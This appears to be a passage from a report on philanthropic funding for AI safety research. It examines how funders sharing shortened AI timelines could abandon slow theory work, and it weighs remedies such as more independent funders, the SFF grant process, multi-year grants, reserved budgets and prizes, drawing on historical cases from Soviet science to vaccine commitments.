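Private funders have replaced only a little of the lost American money. Physics Today (2026) reports that more scientists are applying to philanthropic programmes. The Kavli Foundation is increasing its fellowships from 5 to as many as 20 for scientists whose work has been disrupted, in a year when NIH alone made about 3,500 fewer awards than usual.

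### Emergency grants to Soviet scientists

Soviet science had almost a single funder. According to *Science in the New Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the Academy of Sciences ran several hundred institutes and paid for them with block grants from the central government. Most of that money disappeared after the Soviet Union broke up. Dezhina and Graham (2002) describe leading scientists moving to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, and thousands of others giving up science.

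The financier George Soros funded emergency grants to more than 28,000 scientists. Each grant was worth about $500, a large sum for a Russian scientist at the time. A formula determined who was eligible. Scientists just above the cut-off were probably much like those just below it, so later differences between them are good evidence of the grants' effect.

Ganguli (2017), in *Saving Soviet Science*, found that the grants more than doubled the publications of scientists near the cut-off and kept significantly more of them in science, with long-lasting effects. In an earlier version of the study (Ganguli, 2011), she matched scientists to their papers and locations in the Web of Science, a database of journal articles. Her method provides little evidence about the most eminent scientists, who were well above the cut-off and may have found other support. Papers in a database are also an imperfect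 measure of good research.

Studies often find that in normal times, grants barely affect how much scientists publish. Ganguli attributes this to money having a much larger effect when there is very little of it. This supports the earlier model's assumption of diminishing returns and suggests that a second funder can save much of a field without replacing everything the first one paid.

The speed of Soros's grants may have mattered as much as their size. They reached people who still had laboratories, colleagues and some connection to an institute. Five years later, the same $500 grants would have had to bring back people who had emigrated or started businesses.

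### The cost of changing topic

A funder that moves researchers from slow work to fast work may want to move them back if its timelines lengthen. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's work. It uses NIH's targeted calls, which set money aside for research on a chosen topic. To apply, some scientists had to move further from their earlier work than others. Myers compared who applied for larger and smaller amounts to infer how much extra funding would persuade someone to move.

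He found that even a small change of topic required a substantial amount of money. A scientist's existing knowledge, equipment and contacts are worth less in a new area. But the scientists who pursued targeted calls seemed to be more productive, perhaps by enough to outweigh the extra cost.

These scientists could refuse to move because they could apply for NIH's ordinary grants on the topics they already studied. A theorist whose only funder has dropped her line of research doesn't have that option, so a funder can push her into other work for much less money than Myers's results suggest. But to get her back later, the funder has to offer enough to make her give up the new job and skills she has by then.

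The asymmetry strengthens the case for keeping a small core group while a line of research is out of favour. Let k be the yearly cost of the core group, t the number of years the line is out of favour, q the chance that the funder will want it back, and R the extra cost of rebuilding it from nothing. Keeping the group is cheaper on average if

qR > kt.

Suppose the group costs $500,000 a year and the line is out of favour for three years, so kt is $1.5 million. If there is a 30% chance that the funder will want the line back, keeping the group is worthwhile when R, the extra cost of rebuilding, is more than $5 million. This leaves out the value of the research the group does in the meantime, which would make keeping it more attractive. Nobody has measured R for a line of AI safety research, and it would depend heavily on whether the people who left could be persuaded to return.

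### Britain's cuts to AI research

The NIH delays and the Soviet collapse had nothing to do with whether anyone believed in the research, but belief did matter in a well-known case from the history of AI. In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, to review the field. His 1973 report approved of practical automation and of using computers to study the brain, but was dismissive of the research on general-purpose robots that was supposed to connect the two. Lighthill argued that programs that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones because the number of possibilities they had to search grew explosively.

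After the council cut its support, substantial AI research continued at only a few British universities. The government resumed large-scale funding a decade later, in 1983, through the Alvey Programme, which it set up largely because it feared competition from Japan.

Lighthill's report resembles a correlated update in that a single outside reviewer changed a dominant funder's mind, and a whole group of projects suffered together. But its effect on beliefs was the opposite of a shortened timeline, because it made people expect less from AI and, in effect, expect it later.

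It is also hard to say how much of the decline the Lighthill report caused. The council had commissioned it partly because of disputes within the large AI group at Edinburgh, so some cuts might have come anyway. In the United States, DARPA (then called ARPA) also became less willing to fund open-ended AI research in the same period, without a similar report to prompt it.

Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student at Edinburgh during these years, working on neural networks, which few people there thought promising. He later struggled to find funding in Britain and moved to the United States, then to Toronto in 1987. His research continued because funders in other countries had different priorities.

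### Canada and neural networks

The usual account of neural networks is more hopeful, because it credits one patient funder with supporting the research until it worked. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, a nonprofit that supports long-running research networks, helped bring Hinton to Toronto. In 2004, when most machine-learning researchers had lost interest in neural networks, it started a programme on them under his leadership, with members including Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. In 2012 Hinton and two of his students won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and neural networks soon came to dominate AI.

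But the institute was one of several funders. Hinton and Bengio had university posts and grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. Bell Labs had employed LeCun in the 1990s, when he built neural networks that read cheques, and DARPA later supported his group's work on robots that learned to navigate. In London, the Gatsby Charitable Foundation had funded the neuroscience unit that Hinton set up in 1998. Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland was developing other kinds of neural network with European public money.

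The 2012 victory also depended on work funded for purposes other than saving neural networks. Nvidia had developed its graphics processors for video games, and Fei-Fei Li's group had assembled the huge collection of labelled images the contest was based on.

The Canadian programme probably helped. Despite its small budget, it regularly brought scattered researchers together and gave students a reason to think the subject had a future. No one knows how much later the breakthrough would have come without it. Patient funders have surely also supported unpopular ideas that never worked, but few people write histories of those.

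A similar programme for agent foundations would start from a weaker position. The Canadian institute could do a lot with a small budget because universities were already paying most of its members' salaries. Independent theorists, like those who left MIRI, would need funding for their living expenses before they could benefit from a workshop.

### How far the evidence applies to AI safety

The nuclear field is the closest match to AI safety in size and structure. It was a small group of nonprofits with one dominant donor, and its progress took decades. But its organisations were mostly older, some had large reserves, and its remaining donors had little money to spare. AI safety funders expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, and a theory group that costs $2 million a year would need about 0.1% of that. Funders could easily afford this, so if they all abandoned such a group, it would be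 because none of them believed in it. A new donor who did believe in it could save the group for much less money than it would have taken to replace MacArthur.

The figures from NIH laboratories apply less directly to AI safety because biomedical research has many thousands of laboratories, so if one closes, others know its methods. A line of AI safety research may have ten people. If a funding gap raised each person's chance of leaving by 3 percentage points, the team would lose only an extra 0.3 people on average, but anyone who left could be the only person able to train newcomers.

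Pay is probably the largest difference. Soviet scientists had few good jobs available at home, so $500 could keep someone in research. An AI safety researcher may be able to earn several times her salary at an AI company, and a small emergency grant would do little to stop her from leaving. But most people who still work on independent theory in 2026 have already turned down that kind of money. They may leave only when they can no longer earn a living, in which case a modest salary would be enough to keep them.

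If they do go to AI companies, the loss is harder to assess than that of a scientist who leaves research altogether, because many would still work on safety and gain experience with the most advanced models. But Myers's findings suggest that bringing most of them back to their old subject would be expensive, and high pay at the companies would make it more so.

The rescued Soviet scientists and the staff of interrupted NIH laboratories had lost funding but still believed in their research. A rescue grant would help AI safety theorists less if they had shared their funders' timeline update and lost confidence in their own work.

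## More independent funders as a remedy

If slow research can survive because a few funders disagree with the rest, an obvious remedy is to have more funders. In July 2026, an adviser to wealthy donors argued that two funders the size of Coefficient Giving would be better than one twice as large. He acknowledged a conflict of interest, since he also runs a small fund.

He judges over-concentration separately for each grantee, by whether another funder could cover most of its budget if the main funder left. He thinks that often no other funder could. He has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea.

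More funders could support a small theory group than a large one. All thirteen funders in Manifund's table expect to give at least $4 million in 2026, so any of them could afford a group that costs $2 million a year. Only the OpenAI Foundation and Longview expect to give more in total than the $160 million that Resolution received from Coefficient Giving.

But a funder that can afford a project may not want to fund it. Suppose two funders could each pay for the whole slow line, and each has a 37% chance of keeping it, as in the earlier model. The line survives 60% of the time if they decide independently, but only 39% of the time if their decisions have a correlation of 0.9, which is barely more than the 37% with one funder twice as large.

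### What a second large funder would cost

Another funder like Coefficient Giving would need dozens of experienced grantmakers, and Hazell guesses that there are only 30 to 60 in AI safety worldwide. It would probably hire some of them from existing funders, and they might bring the same AI timelines with them. The adviser replies that new funders can recruit outside effective altruism, for instance among the roughly 260,000 aid professionals who recently lost their jobs. These recruits could run a grants programme well, but few could judge a proposal in agent foundations. If they consulted the same 10 to 20 experts as everyone else, the new funder would add little independent judgement.

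Two funders may also investigate the same application, or both pay for the same project by accident. This waste is probably tolerable. Under Karnofsky's rule of thumb, a funder that lost 5% of its budget to duplicated work would do only about 1.5% less good. The loss could be much larger if inexperienced grantmakers chose worse projects.

The adviser also doubts that any large funder can more than double its giving in a year, so money from newly rich AI employees might sit unspent if they all gave it to the same funder. Coefficient Giving expects its AI grants to more than double in 2026, so the limit is not firm.

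### When one enthusiastic funder can do harm

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described a more serious problem, which they called the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take an action alone, the person who most overestimates its benefits is the most likely to take it. Adding funders therefore makes a harmful project more likely to get funded, even if most funders would reject it.

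If each of five independent funders has a 10% chance of backing a harmful project, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With fifteen funders, it is 79%. The adviser thinks the new AI wealth could create somewhat fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size.

The same independence keeps good research alive. Funders can reduce the danger by agreeing to require a second or third backer, but they then lose some of the protection for unpopular work:

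| Backers required, out of five independent funders | Harmful project (10% chance with each) | Slow line of research (37% chance with each) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 41% | 90% |
| Two | 8% | 61% |
| Three | 1% | 27% |

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommended that people who can each act alone talk to one another and give weight to the others' reluctance. The adviser thinks a handful of funders who consult one another would mostly avoid this "unilateralist's curse", whereas a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. However, funders who consult one another may also adopt one another's AI timelines.

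Requiring a second backer makes sense mainly for projects that could do irreversible harm, such as research that might speed up dangerous AI. Theoretical research can also pose this risk, and MIRI kept some of its work private out of that concern. But a typical doctorate in agent foundations carries little such risk, so one willing funder should be enough.

### Turning evaluators' ratings into grants

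The Survival and Flourishing Fund tries to protect minority opinions within a single grant round. Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant showing how much good every further dollar would do. The donor draws similar curves showing how much he values each evaluator's judgement. Software then allocates the money in turns, giving each evaluator's next dollars to the applicant where that evaluator thinks they would then do the most good (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023). Evaluators can revise their curves after discussion, and the donor can adjust the final amounts.

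Suppose two evaluators have $100,000 each. One rates a theory group 9 out of 10 and a monitoring project 6, while the other rates them 1 and 6. A committee that averaged the ratings would give all $200,000 to the monitoring project, which averages 6 to the theory group's 5. If the evaluators instead take turns allocating their own money, the theory group gets the first evaluator's $100,000. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* says the process is intended to let a project receive funding even if only one evaluator is excited about it.

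The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round had three groups of evaluators, called tracks. In the fund's list of results, 30 of the 88 grants came entirely from a single track. The organisation Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems got $1,002,000 from one track and $12,000 from another. Two of the tracks had special themes, freedom and fairness, so some of these differences reflect different instructions rather than different opinions.

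The evaluators in that round also recommended about $1.7 million for agent foundations and closely related theory, in seven grants of $79,000 to $593,000. One evaluator, Soares, had helped make the decision for MIRI to part with its theorists a year earlier. Tallinn was the only donor, so the theorists recommended for these grants had a funder and evaluators separate from Coefficient Giving.

The fund also includes a simulated evaluator that averages everyone's curves. In the example above, it would choose the monitoring project. It directed 10% of the money in 2025 and 16% in the 2026 main round. If its share keeps growing, the process will protect unpopular projects less well.

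Evaluators are short of time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, reported that evaluators in the fund's latest round were expected to review over 200 applications in about 30 hours, or about nine minutes each. He spent much longer and still felt rushed. Another evaluator complained in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the process was slow and bad for applicants, but guessed that its grants did over half as much good as a better system could have done with the same budget. An evaluator with nine minutes per application may rely on familiar names or a colleague's notes, which would put unusual theory at a disadvantage.

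A recommendation no longer guarantees a grant. In 2026, the company that runs the process refused to handle some grants that evaluators had recommended. It consulted a panel of nine outside organisations on 30 to 35 disputed proposals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFC Advisory Organizations Panel* explains that the panel only gives advice, although early messages to evaluators wrongly suggested that it could veto grants. Such checks can stop a harmful project, but they let a single company block a project that has an enthusiastic evaluator and a willing donor.

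### Forty budgets from one donor

Most applicants to these rounds first need a speculation grant, a faster grant that one person can approve alone. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, about 40 "speculators" have budgets averaging around $500,000, and a grant can come through within a week. Over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

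A proposal is therefore considered if the applicant persuades just one of 40 speculators. If each speculator read the proposal and independently had a 10% chance of liking it, over 98% of proposals would be considered. But all the money comes from Tallinn, and he or an adviser to the fund chooses the speculators.

The rule for refilling budgets also makes speculators less independent than they look. In the fund's example, a speculator, Alice, starts with $200,000 and grants $50,000 to an institute. Evaluators in the next round judge that the grant did as much good as $33,000 spent on the round's best use. Tallinn has chosen to refill budgets at three times that value, so Alice gets $99,000 back, which brings her budget to $249,000.

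Tying speculators' budgets to later evaluations rewards them for predicting what the evaluators will like. A speculator who spent a $400,000 budget on eight $50,000 grants for slow theory would have nothing left if the evaluators judged all eight worthless. If the evaluators shortened their timelines, speculators who wanted to keep their budgets would have a reason to avoid slow research even if they still believed in it.

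After FTX collapsed in 2022, Tallinn doubled the speculation budgets to help grantees who had lost money. The extra money appears to have come out of the fund's next main round. A second donor could keep some projects going through the emergency, but it did not replace FTX as a funder.

### Shared platforms, regranting and pooled money

Lightcone Commons uses a version of the same process for any number of donors. Donors and evaluators each rank the projects they want to fund and set a limit for each project. Donors who choose the same project split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. If one donor has $10 million, another has $1 million, and both are willing to give a project up to $110,000, the first would pay $100,000 and the second $10,000.

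If the larger donor changed its mind before the round closed, the software would charge the smaller donor the full $110,000, provided it had the money. This is a small, automatic version of the replacement the donor adviser wanted. No donor can block another's grant. But by default, evaluators and donors can see one another's rankings, and donors can revise their choices until everyone approves the final result. This lets them correct one another's mistakes, but it can also lead to herding.

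At least five of the fifteen evaluators whom Manifund lists as confirmed for the platform have also been speculators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, including Mowshowitz, Soares and Yudkowsky. A theorist rejected by one may therefore face some of the same judges at the other. Evaluators also earn 2% of the money they direct, so they have a financial reason to appeal to the donors with the largest budgets.

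Regranting is a simpler remedy, in which a donor gives a budget to someone she trusts, called a regrantor, who then chooses projects alone. On Manifund's platform, applicants can get an answer in days. Donors there gave $7.05 million to about 167 projects between January and 1 November 2026, an average of $42,000 each. That is enough to support an independent theorist for some months while she looks for a longer grant.

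The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute, has the opposite structure to speculation grants. Its backers include Schmidt Sciences, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, but a single programme distributes their money. If the people who run it lost interest in a line of research, that research would lose all the pooled funding at once, whatever each backer thought. The pool makes researchers less dependent on Moskovitz, but some of the money comes from companies whose systems they study.

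None of these funds publishes an official timeline, so the last column below covers only how free their decision-makers are to disagree.

| Source of grants | Is the money independent of Coefficient Giving's main donors? | Are the evaluators independent of Coefficient Giving? | Can their timelines differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund rounds | Yes in 2025, about half in 2026 | Largely: part-time evaluators from outside | Yes, though evaluators discuss their ratings |
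| Speculation grants | Yes, when Tallinn was the only donor | Largely: Tallinn or an adviser chooses them | Yes, but later evaluators control their refills |
| Lightcone Commons | Partly, since Moskovitz is a donor | Largely, but they overlap with the two groups above | Yes, though rankings are visible by default |
| Manifund regranting | Depends on the donor | Depends on the regrantor | Yes, since each regrantor decides alone |
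| Alignment Project | The named backers are separate | The Institute runs its own process | Unclear |

### Coefficient Giving's call for other funders

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, also wants more funders to join the field. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), it acknowledged that much of the field's money came from it and Good Ventures, and that other funders could correct its blind spots. For example, it had been slow to see that better AI was making technical safety research more productive, and it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that research.

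This example is good evidence that a second funder can make up for the first one's mistake, and it comes from the funder that made the mistake. But AI progress had made the neglected research more valuable, so the example doesn't show that a second funder would support research that AI progress seemed to make obsolete.

By its own estimate, Coefficient Giving can usually offer outside donors grants that are 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal grants in AI safety. One reason is that Good Ventures declines some good opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups. Donors who follow Coefficient Giving's recommendations add funding but still rely on its judgment. It was advising more than 20 donors on AI safety in 2025 and appointed someone in October 2026 to expand this service. Donors who want a more independent view can turn to Longview or the Tactical Opportunities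 Fund, both of which Coefficient Giving recommends.

New donors also need different organisations to fund. Leicht argues in *The Flood* that AI safety advocacy in Washington has only a few established organisations, most of them committed to the same political strategy, so donors who disagree with that strategy may still end up funding it. Long-horizon research could have the same problem. A donor who wanted to support agent foundations after its existing groups had closed would first have to find people willing to start a new one.

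Many of Coefficient Giving's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. A dollar from a new donor can therefore add about two dollars to a grantee's funding, because it lets the grantee accept about one more dollar from Good Ventures. Coefficient Giving has occasionally made this explicit by offering to match other donations one for one. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers matching pledges at various rates, and these pledges made up 28% of the money it recommended in 2025.

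Matching encourages grantees to find more donors, but it also makes the amount they can take from one donor depend on what the others give. Suppose a theory group gets $1 million from Coefficient Giving and $1 million from others, and refuses to take more than half its budget from one funder. If the other donors cut their support to $500,000, the group can accept only $500,000 from Coefficient Giving. It loses half its budget even though its largest funder is still willing to give $1 million.

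Unclaimed pledges cause a similar problem. Of the $1,014,000 that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems, $994,000 was a matching pledge. If no other donor had given that year, the organisation would have received only $20,000 of this. A cap on any one funder's share still protects a group if that funder leaves, because the group loses at most half its money. But once a group has several donors, a strict cap or a matching condition can do more harm than good, and funders could agree to suspend it when another donor withdraws.

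### Whether more funders mean more varied research

There is little direct evidence on whether many small funders support more varied science than one large funder with the same total budget. The closest studies measure other things, such as how impact varies with grant size. In 2013, Jean-Michel Fortin and David Currie found that Canadian university researchers with larger grants had less scientific impact per dollar. This favours spreading money among more researchers, but a single funder could do that by making smaller grants.

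Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin studied what happened to areas of biomedical research after an eminent scientist died early. People who had never worked with the scientist published more in the area, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. If a leading scientist can deter newcomers with different ideas, a dominant funder might too, though the study did not test the effect of funders.

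More funders do not always mean much more money for theory, since Coefficient Giving already spends more on mathematical safety research than the Survival and Flourishing Fund does. The smaller fund's advantage may be its choice of recipients. Its seven theory grants went to small programmes and individual researchers, and a large funder short of staff time has little reason to assess a $79,000 grant.

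A better test would compare funders' decisions on the same proposals for long-horizon research. Lightcone Commons already imports applications from other funders, so it could record which proposals each evaluator would support and how soon that evaluator expects transformative AI. If evaluators with very different timelines kept choosing the same projects, adding more evaluators would do little for long-horizon research.

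## Multi-year grants and other commitments made in advance

Adding funders protects slow research only if some of them still believe in it after a timeline update. A funder can also protect the research by making an advance commitment, which is a promise of money or a decision rule, set beforehand, that stops the funder from ending support as soon as its beliefs change. The funder then has less freedom to move the money if it finds a better use for it.

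### Multi-year grants

The simplest commitment is a grant that lasts several years and doesn't depend on early results. The recipient can hire staff and take on students without worrying about next year's forecasts. In 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended $25.6 million over three years for BlueDot Impact's general costs, according to Good Ventures. An earlier grant from Open Philanthropy (2024) gave BlueDot about $5 million over two years, so the new one pays about 3.4 times as much per year.

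BlueDot now makes its own grants, and Manifund reports that BlueDot's Seed Grants for new projects last 6 to 12 months. A researcher who depends on one can have less than a year of secure funding, even though BlueDot had three years of it. Multi-year grants also don't always support long-horizon research. For example, Coefficient Giving has promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which works largely on controlling AI systems that companies might build soon.

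If a timeline update comes at a random moment, a three-year grant will protect a team for only another year and a half on average. A funder can instead add a year to the grant every year, so that the team always has two to three years of funding left. But if the funder pays in instalments, a collapse like that of FTX would still end the grant.

Some funders commit money to a field rather than a particular team. The German technology investor Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years to reduce risks from advanced AI, according to GTR Foundation's *German Tech Investor Jan Beckers Commits €50 Million to Reduce Risks* (2026). That works out to between about €7 million and €17 million a year, so he could respond to a timeline update by spending faster. The promise protects total funding for AI safety more than slow projects, though the foundation offers some organisations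 multi-year support.

Beckers evidently considers the problem urgent. The German announcement from his GTR Foundation, *Deutscher Tech-Investor Jan Beckers stellt 50 Millionen Euro bereit* (2026), cites recent calls for caution from Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk. Even so, he was willing to commit money for up to seven years.

### Patient funding in biology

Some of the best evidence on long-term funding comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private American charity, with similar scientists who relied on NIH grants. The institute appointed scientists for five years, let them change projects, and was lenient at their first review. It gave those it dropped two more years of reduced funding. NIH grants usually paid for a specified project, and the money stopped if the scientist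 failed to renew the grant.

The study followed 73 scientists whom the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes. Azoulay and colleagues gave more weight to prizewinners whose earlier careers resembled those of the institute's scientists, then compared how each group's output changed. They estimated that an appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number of papers among the most-cited 1% by 96%.

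The institute's scientists also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, after adjusting for the papers' age. This suggests that they took more risks, since more failures would be less likely if the institute had merely picked rising stars. Azoulay told MIT News that researchers have to believe "short-term failure will not be punished".

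Selection could still explain part of the difference, because the institute's reviewers may have recognised promise that didn't show in publication records. An appointment also brought prestige and generous funding, so the study can't isolate the effect of the funder's patience. The 96% figure therefore probably overstates what longer grants alone would achieve. The results are also hard to apply to independent theorists, many of whom have no comparable record for a funder to judge before promising five years of support.

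### Keeping a small team alive

A funder that has decided to cut a line of research can still keep the small core group described earlier. Suppose rebuilding the line after everyone had left would cost three years of its full budget. Keeping a fifth of the line running for three years costs 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 of a year's budget, which is worthwhile if the chance that the funder will want the line back is above 0.6/3, or 20%. For a line that costs $10 million a year, the funder would pay $6 million to avoid a possible bill of $30 million.

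Kokotajlo's forecast gives roughly a 60% chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by late 2029. If the funder would have no use for the line of research once transformative AI arrives, it needs at least a one in three chance of wanting the line back in the cases where transformative AI has not arrived by then.

The 20% threshold depends heavily on its assumptions, one of which is that money does as much good later as it does now. If other uses of the money are growing in value, for instance because an early grant helps a new organisation expand, the opportunity cost of funding the small team is higher than its budget.

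| Change to the example | Lowest chance at which keeping the team is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| A dollar spent elsewhere today does as much good as $1.10 next year | 24% |
| A dollar spent elsewhere today does as much good as $1.30 next year | 35% |
| The line is out of favour for six years | 40% |
| The small team saves only half the cost of rebuilding | 40% |
| The team's research does half as much good as the money would do elsewhere | 10% |

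The last row matters most when a line is only slightly below the funding bar. In the earlier model, the update reduced the slow line's value to 0.6 per dollar, below the bar of 0.7. A dollar spent on the small team would do 86% as much good as a dollar spent at the bar, so the threshold falls to about 3%.

The calculation also leaves out the time it takes to rebuild. A funder that changes its mind in 2029 may have enough money for a new team but not enough time to train it. On the other hand, a fifth of a ten-person team is only two people, and the line of research could still collapse if one of them resigned. The rebuilding cost is also a guess.

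### A rule for cutting funding

Funders could decide in advance how much their forecasts must change before they cut a line of research. For example, a funder might record each January the chance that the line will produce results before transformative AI arrives. If that chance is below 23% two years in a row, the funder reduces the budget to 75%, then 50%, then 25%, and then stops funding the line. If the forecast rises above 23% again, the funder makes no further cuts. In the earlier model, the slow line only just meets the funding bar at 23%.

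| January | Chance of finishing in time | Budget under this rule | Budget if the funder cuts immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 2028 | 20% | 100% | 0% |
| 2029 | 18% | 75% | 0% |
| 2030 | 19% | 50% | 0% |
| 2031 | 17% | 25% | 0% |
| 2032 | 17% | 0% | 0% |

In this example, the rule costs the funder two and a half years of the line's budget. The team has four years between the first low forecast and the end of its funding, so it could stop admitting students and let most of the existing ones finish. If the 2029 forecast had risen to 30%, the funder would have cut nothing.

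Waiting for a second forecast before closing a research line helps if forecasts overreact to news. Even if the forecast is well calibrated, and the funder has no reason to expect next year's to be higher, the cost of restarting can justify the delay. The economist Avinash Dixit showed in 1989 that a firm facing uncertain prices and a cost of re-entering a market should keep operating at a modest loss, because prices might recover. For the same reason, a funder should set its threshold for closing a line somewhat below its threshold for starting one.

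The forecast has to cover the time the research still needs. A ten-year line of research that has gone well for two years needs eight more, and a rule that always required a forecast of the next ten years would not account for the team's progress.

The funder must also choose whose forecast to use. Its own leaders could adjust their forecast to get the decision they wanted. A public forecast, such as the one on Metaculus, would be harder to manipulate, but if many funders relied on the same one, they would all start cutting payments in the same January. The funder could also easily abandon the rule unless the grant agreement entitles the team to the reduced payments.

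### Endowments and reserved budgets

An endowment gives a research group enough capital to live on the returns. This protects the group even if the donor permanently loses interest. It also helps if AI progress stalls and the donor's shares in AI companies lose value, provided the endowment holds other investments.

Endowments are expensive for a funder with short timelines. A group that costs $2 million a year and spends 4% of its endowment annually needs an endowment of $50 million. If transformative AI arrived after ten years and made the research useless, most of that money would never have funded any research. A fund that earned 4% a year but spent everything over ten years would need only about $16 million.

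In February 2025, France, other countries, technology companies and philanthropies founded Current AI with an initial endowment of $400 million (Fortune, 2025), but its purpose is to fund public-interest AI projects, not safety research. A tenured university post gives a theorist some of the protection of an endowment on a smaller scale, because her salary doesn't depend on a funder's forecast.

A cheaper option is for a funder to reserve part of its yearly budget for work that is useful only if AI arrives late. Suppose it gives away $1 billion a year and reserves $20 million. If the reserved money does 0.6 units of good per dollar and could do 0.7 elsewhere, the funder gives up as much good as if it had lost about $2.9 million. If the late-arrival work turns out to be useless, the funder loses the whole $20 million.

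One way to stop a funder's leaders from taking money back after the next timeline update is to promise it to a separate organisation. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) announces a large promise of this kind from Coefficient Giving, for global health. GiveWell, which looks for highly cost-effective charities, committed $418 million in grants in 2025, so the promise would cover more than two years of its grants at that rate. An organisation run by people with long timelines could hold a much smaller reserve for slow AI safety research.

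### Leaving with a final grant

A funder that has firmly decided to leave a field can still give others time to replace it. Open Philanthropy did this in 2021, when it ended its programme to reform criminal justice in the United States. Robinson and Berger (2021), in *Our Criminal Justice Reform Program Is Now an Independent Organization*, explained that the funder had decided it could do more good per dollar by helping people in poorer countries. They still praised the programme's work, so the case is a useful comparison for a line of research that falls below the funding bar without having failed.

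The programme's two leaders moved to a new organisation, Just Impact, which would advise donors and make its own grants. Open Philanthropy gave it about $50 million for three and a half years and left open the possibility of more. The grant record, updated in May 2024, lists the final amount as $52 million. This is about $15 million a year, roughly two thirds of the programme's earlier average.

Five other donors committed a further $39 million at the start, according to Inside Philanthropy's *With More Donors on Board* (2021). By then the team had given or advised on more than $250 million in grants, while Open Philanthropy counted just over $130 million in grants of its own. So other donors were probably already following the team's advice, which would have made it easier for the team to leave. A grantmaker who funds agent foundations from inside a large organisation could prepare for the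 same situation by advising outside donors before the organisation loses interest.

MacArthur gave most of its final nuclear money to organisations that did the work themselves, whereas Open Philanthropy's grant also kept together the people who chose what to fund. Keeping those people together matters for theory because so few grantmakers can judge it. But a new organisation still needs other donors. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, another funder built on a Facebook fortune, also moved its criminal justice work into a separate organisation. Inside Philanthropy's *CZI’s Justice Reform Spinoff Has Ambitious Goals* called that organisation remarkably similar to Just Impact. If several large funders step back from a field around the same time, their new organisations may have to compete for the same replacement donors.

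### Paying for results

With a prize or a promise to buy a product, the funder pays only if someone succeeds, which can be cheap for a funder with short timelines. Suppose it offers $50 million for a theoretical result that is certain to come in ten years unless AI arrives first. If the funder sees a 20% chance that AI takes longer than ten years, it expects to pay $10 million. A researcher who puts that chance at 50% values the offer at $25 million. But she needs an income until then, which would have to come from someone else with long timelines.

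The best-known purchase promise was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that killed more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines that met set standards. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) describes the scheme, which all three economists had helped to design.

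It solved what economists call a hold-up problem, which *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2022) analyses formally. Once a company has paid for research and factories, buyers can demand a price too low to cover those costs. A company that expects this will invest too little or nothing. A doctoral student in agent foundations takes a similar risk, because few funders pay for her skills and any of them could lose interest after she has spent years acquiring them.

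Under the scheme, companies signed ten-year contracts to supply vaccine for no more than $3.50 a dose. Each company's share of the $1.5 billion depended on how much of the expected annual need of 200 million doses it agreed to supply. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year at first, which entitled each to 15% of the fund, or $225 million, paid as extra money on their early sales.

By 2016 countries were receiving more than 160 million doses a year, enough for over 50 million children. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives, but nobody knows how many of the vaccinated children would have received the vaccines without the scheme. To get some idea, they compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which the same organisation bought without an advance commitment. Coverage in poorer countries caught up with the global average almost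 five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine than for the rotavirus vaccine.

One comparison between two vaccines can't rule out other explanations, and an evaluation for Unjournal recommended more checks of the estimates. We also can't learn much from the scheme about encouraging new research, because the vaccines were already in late-stage trials. It mainly encouraged companies to build enough capacity. Kremer and colleagues think that commitments for more distant products might do more good, but that politicians prefer to support something that will succeed while they are still in office.

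Foundational theory is hard to buy in this way because the funder would have to describe the result in advance. A health agency can specify which strains a vaccine must cover, but much of the work in agent foundations is finding the right definitions, and someone could satisfy a badly worded definition without solving the real problem. The designers of the vaccine commitment worried about a similar failure. They thought that requiring countries to pay part of the price would help show whether a product developed many years later was useful, but theory has no obvious customers who could provide the same test.

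Prizes work better for outcomes that people can check. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering between $5 million and $20 million to get the leading AI companies to start inspecting one another's security under independent supervision. The prize has no deadline, so a timeline update doesn't automatically end it. A funder could similarly offer a prize for proving a precisely stated theorem, but an AI system might win it without any new theorists joining the field.

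### When the funder is wrong

Any of these commitments can tie a funder to a mistake. Evidence about AI changes quickly, and a promise that looked sensible in 2026 could be wasteful by 2028. Coefficient Giving kept some flexibility in its grant to Resolution by making about a third of the money depend on hiring and computing needs.

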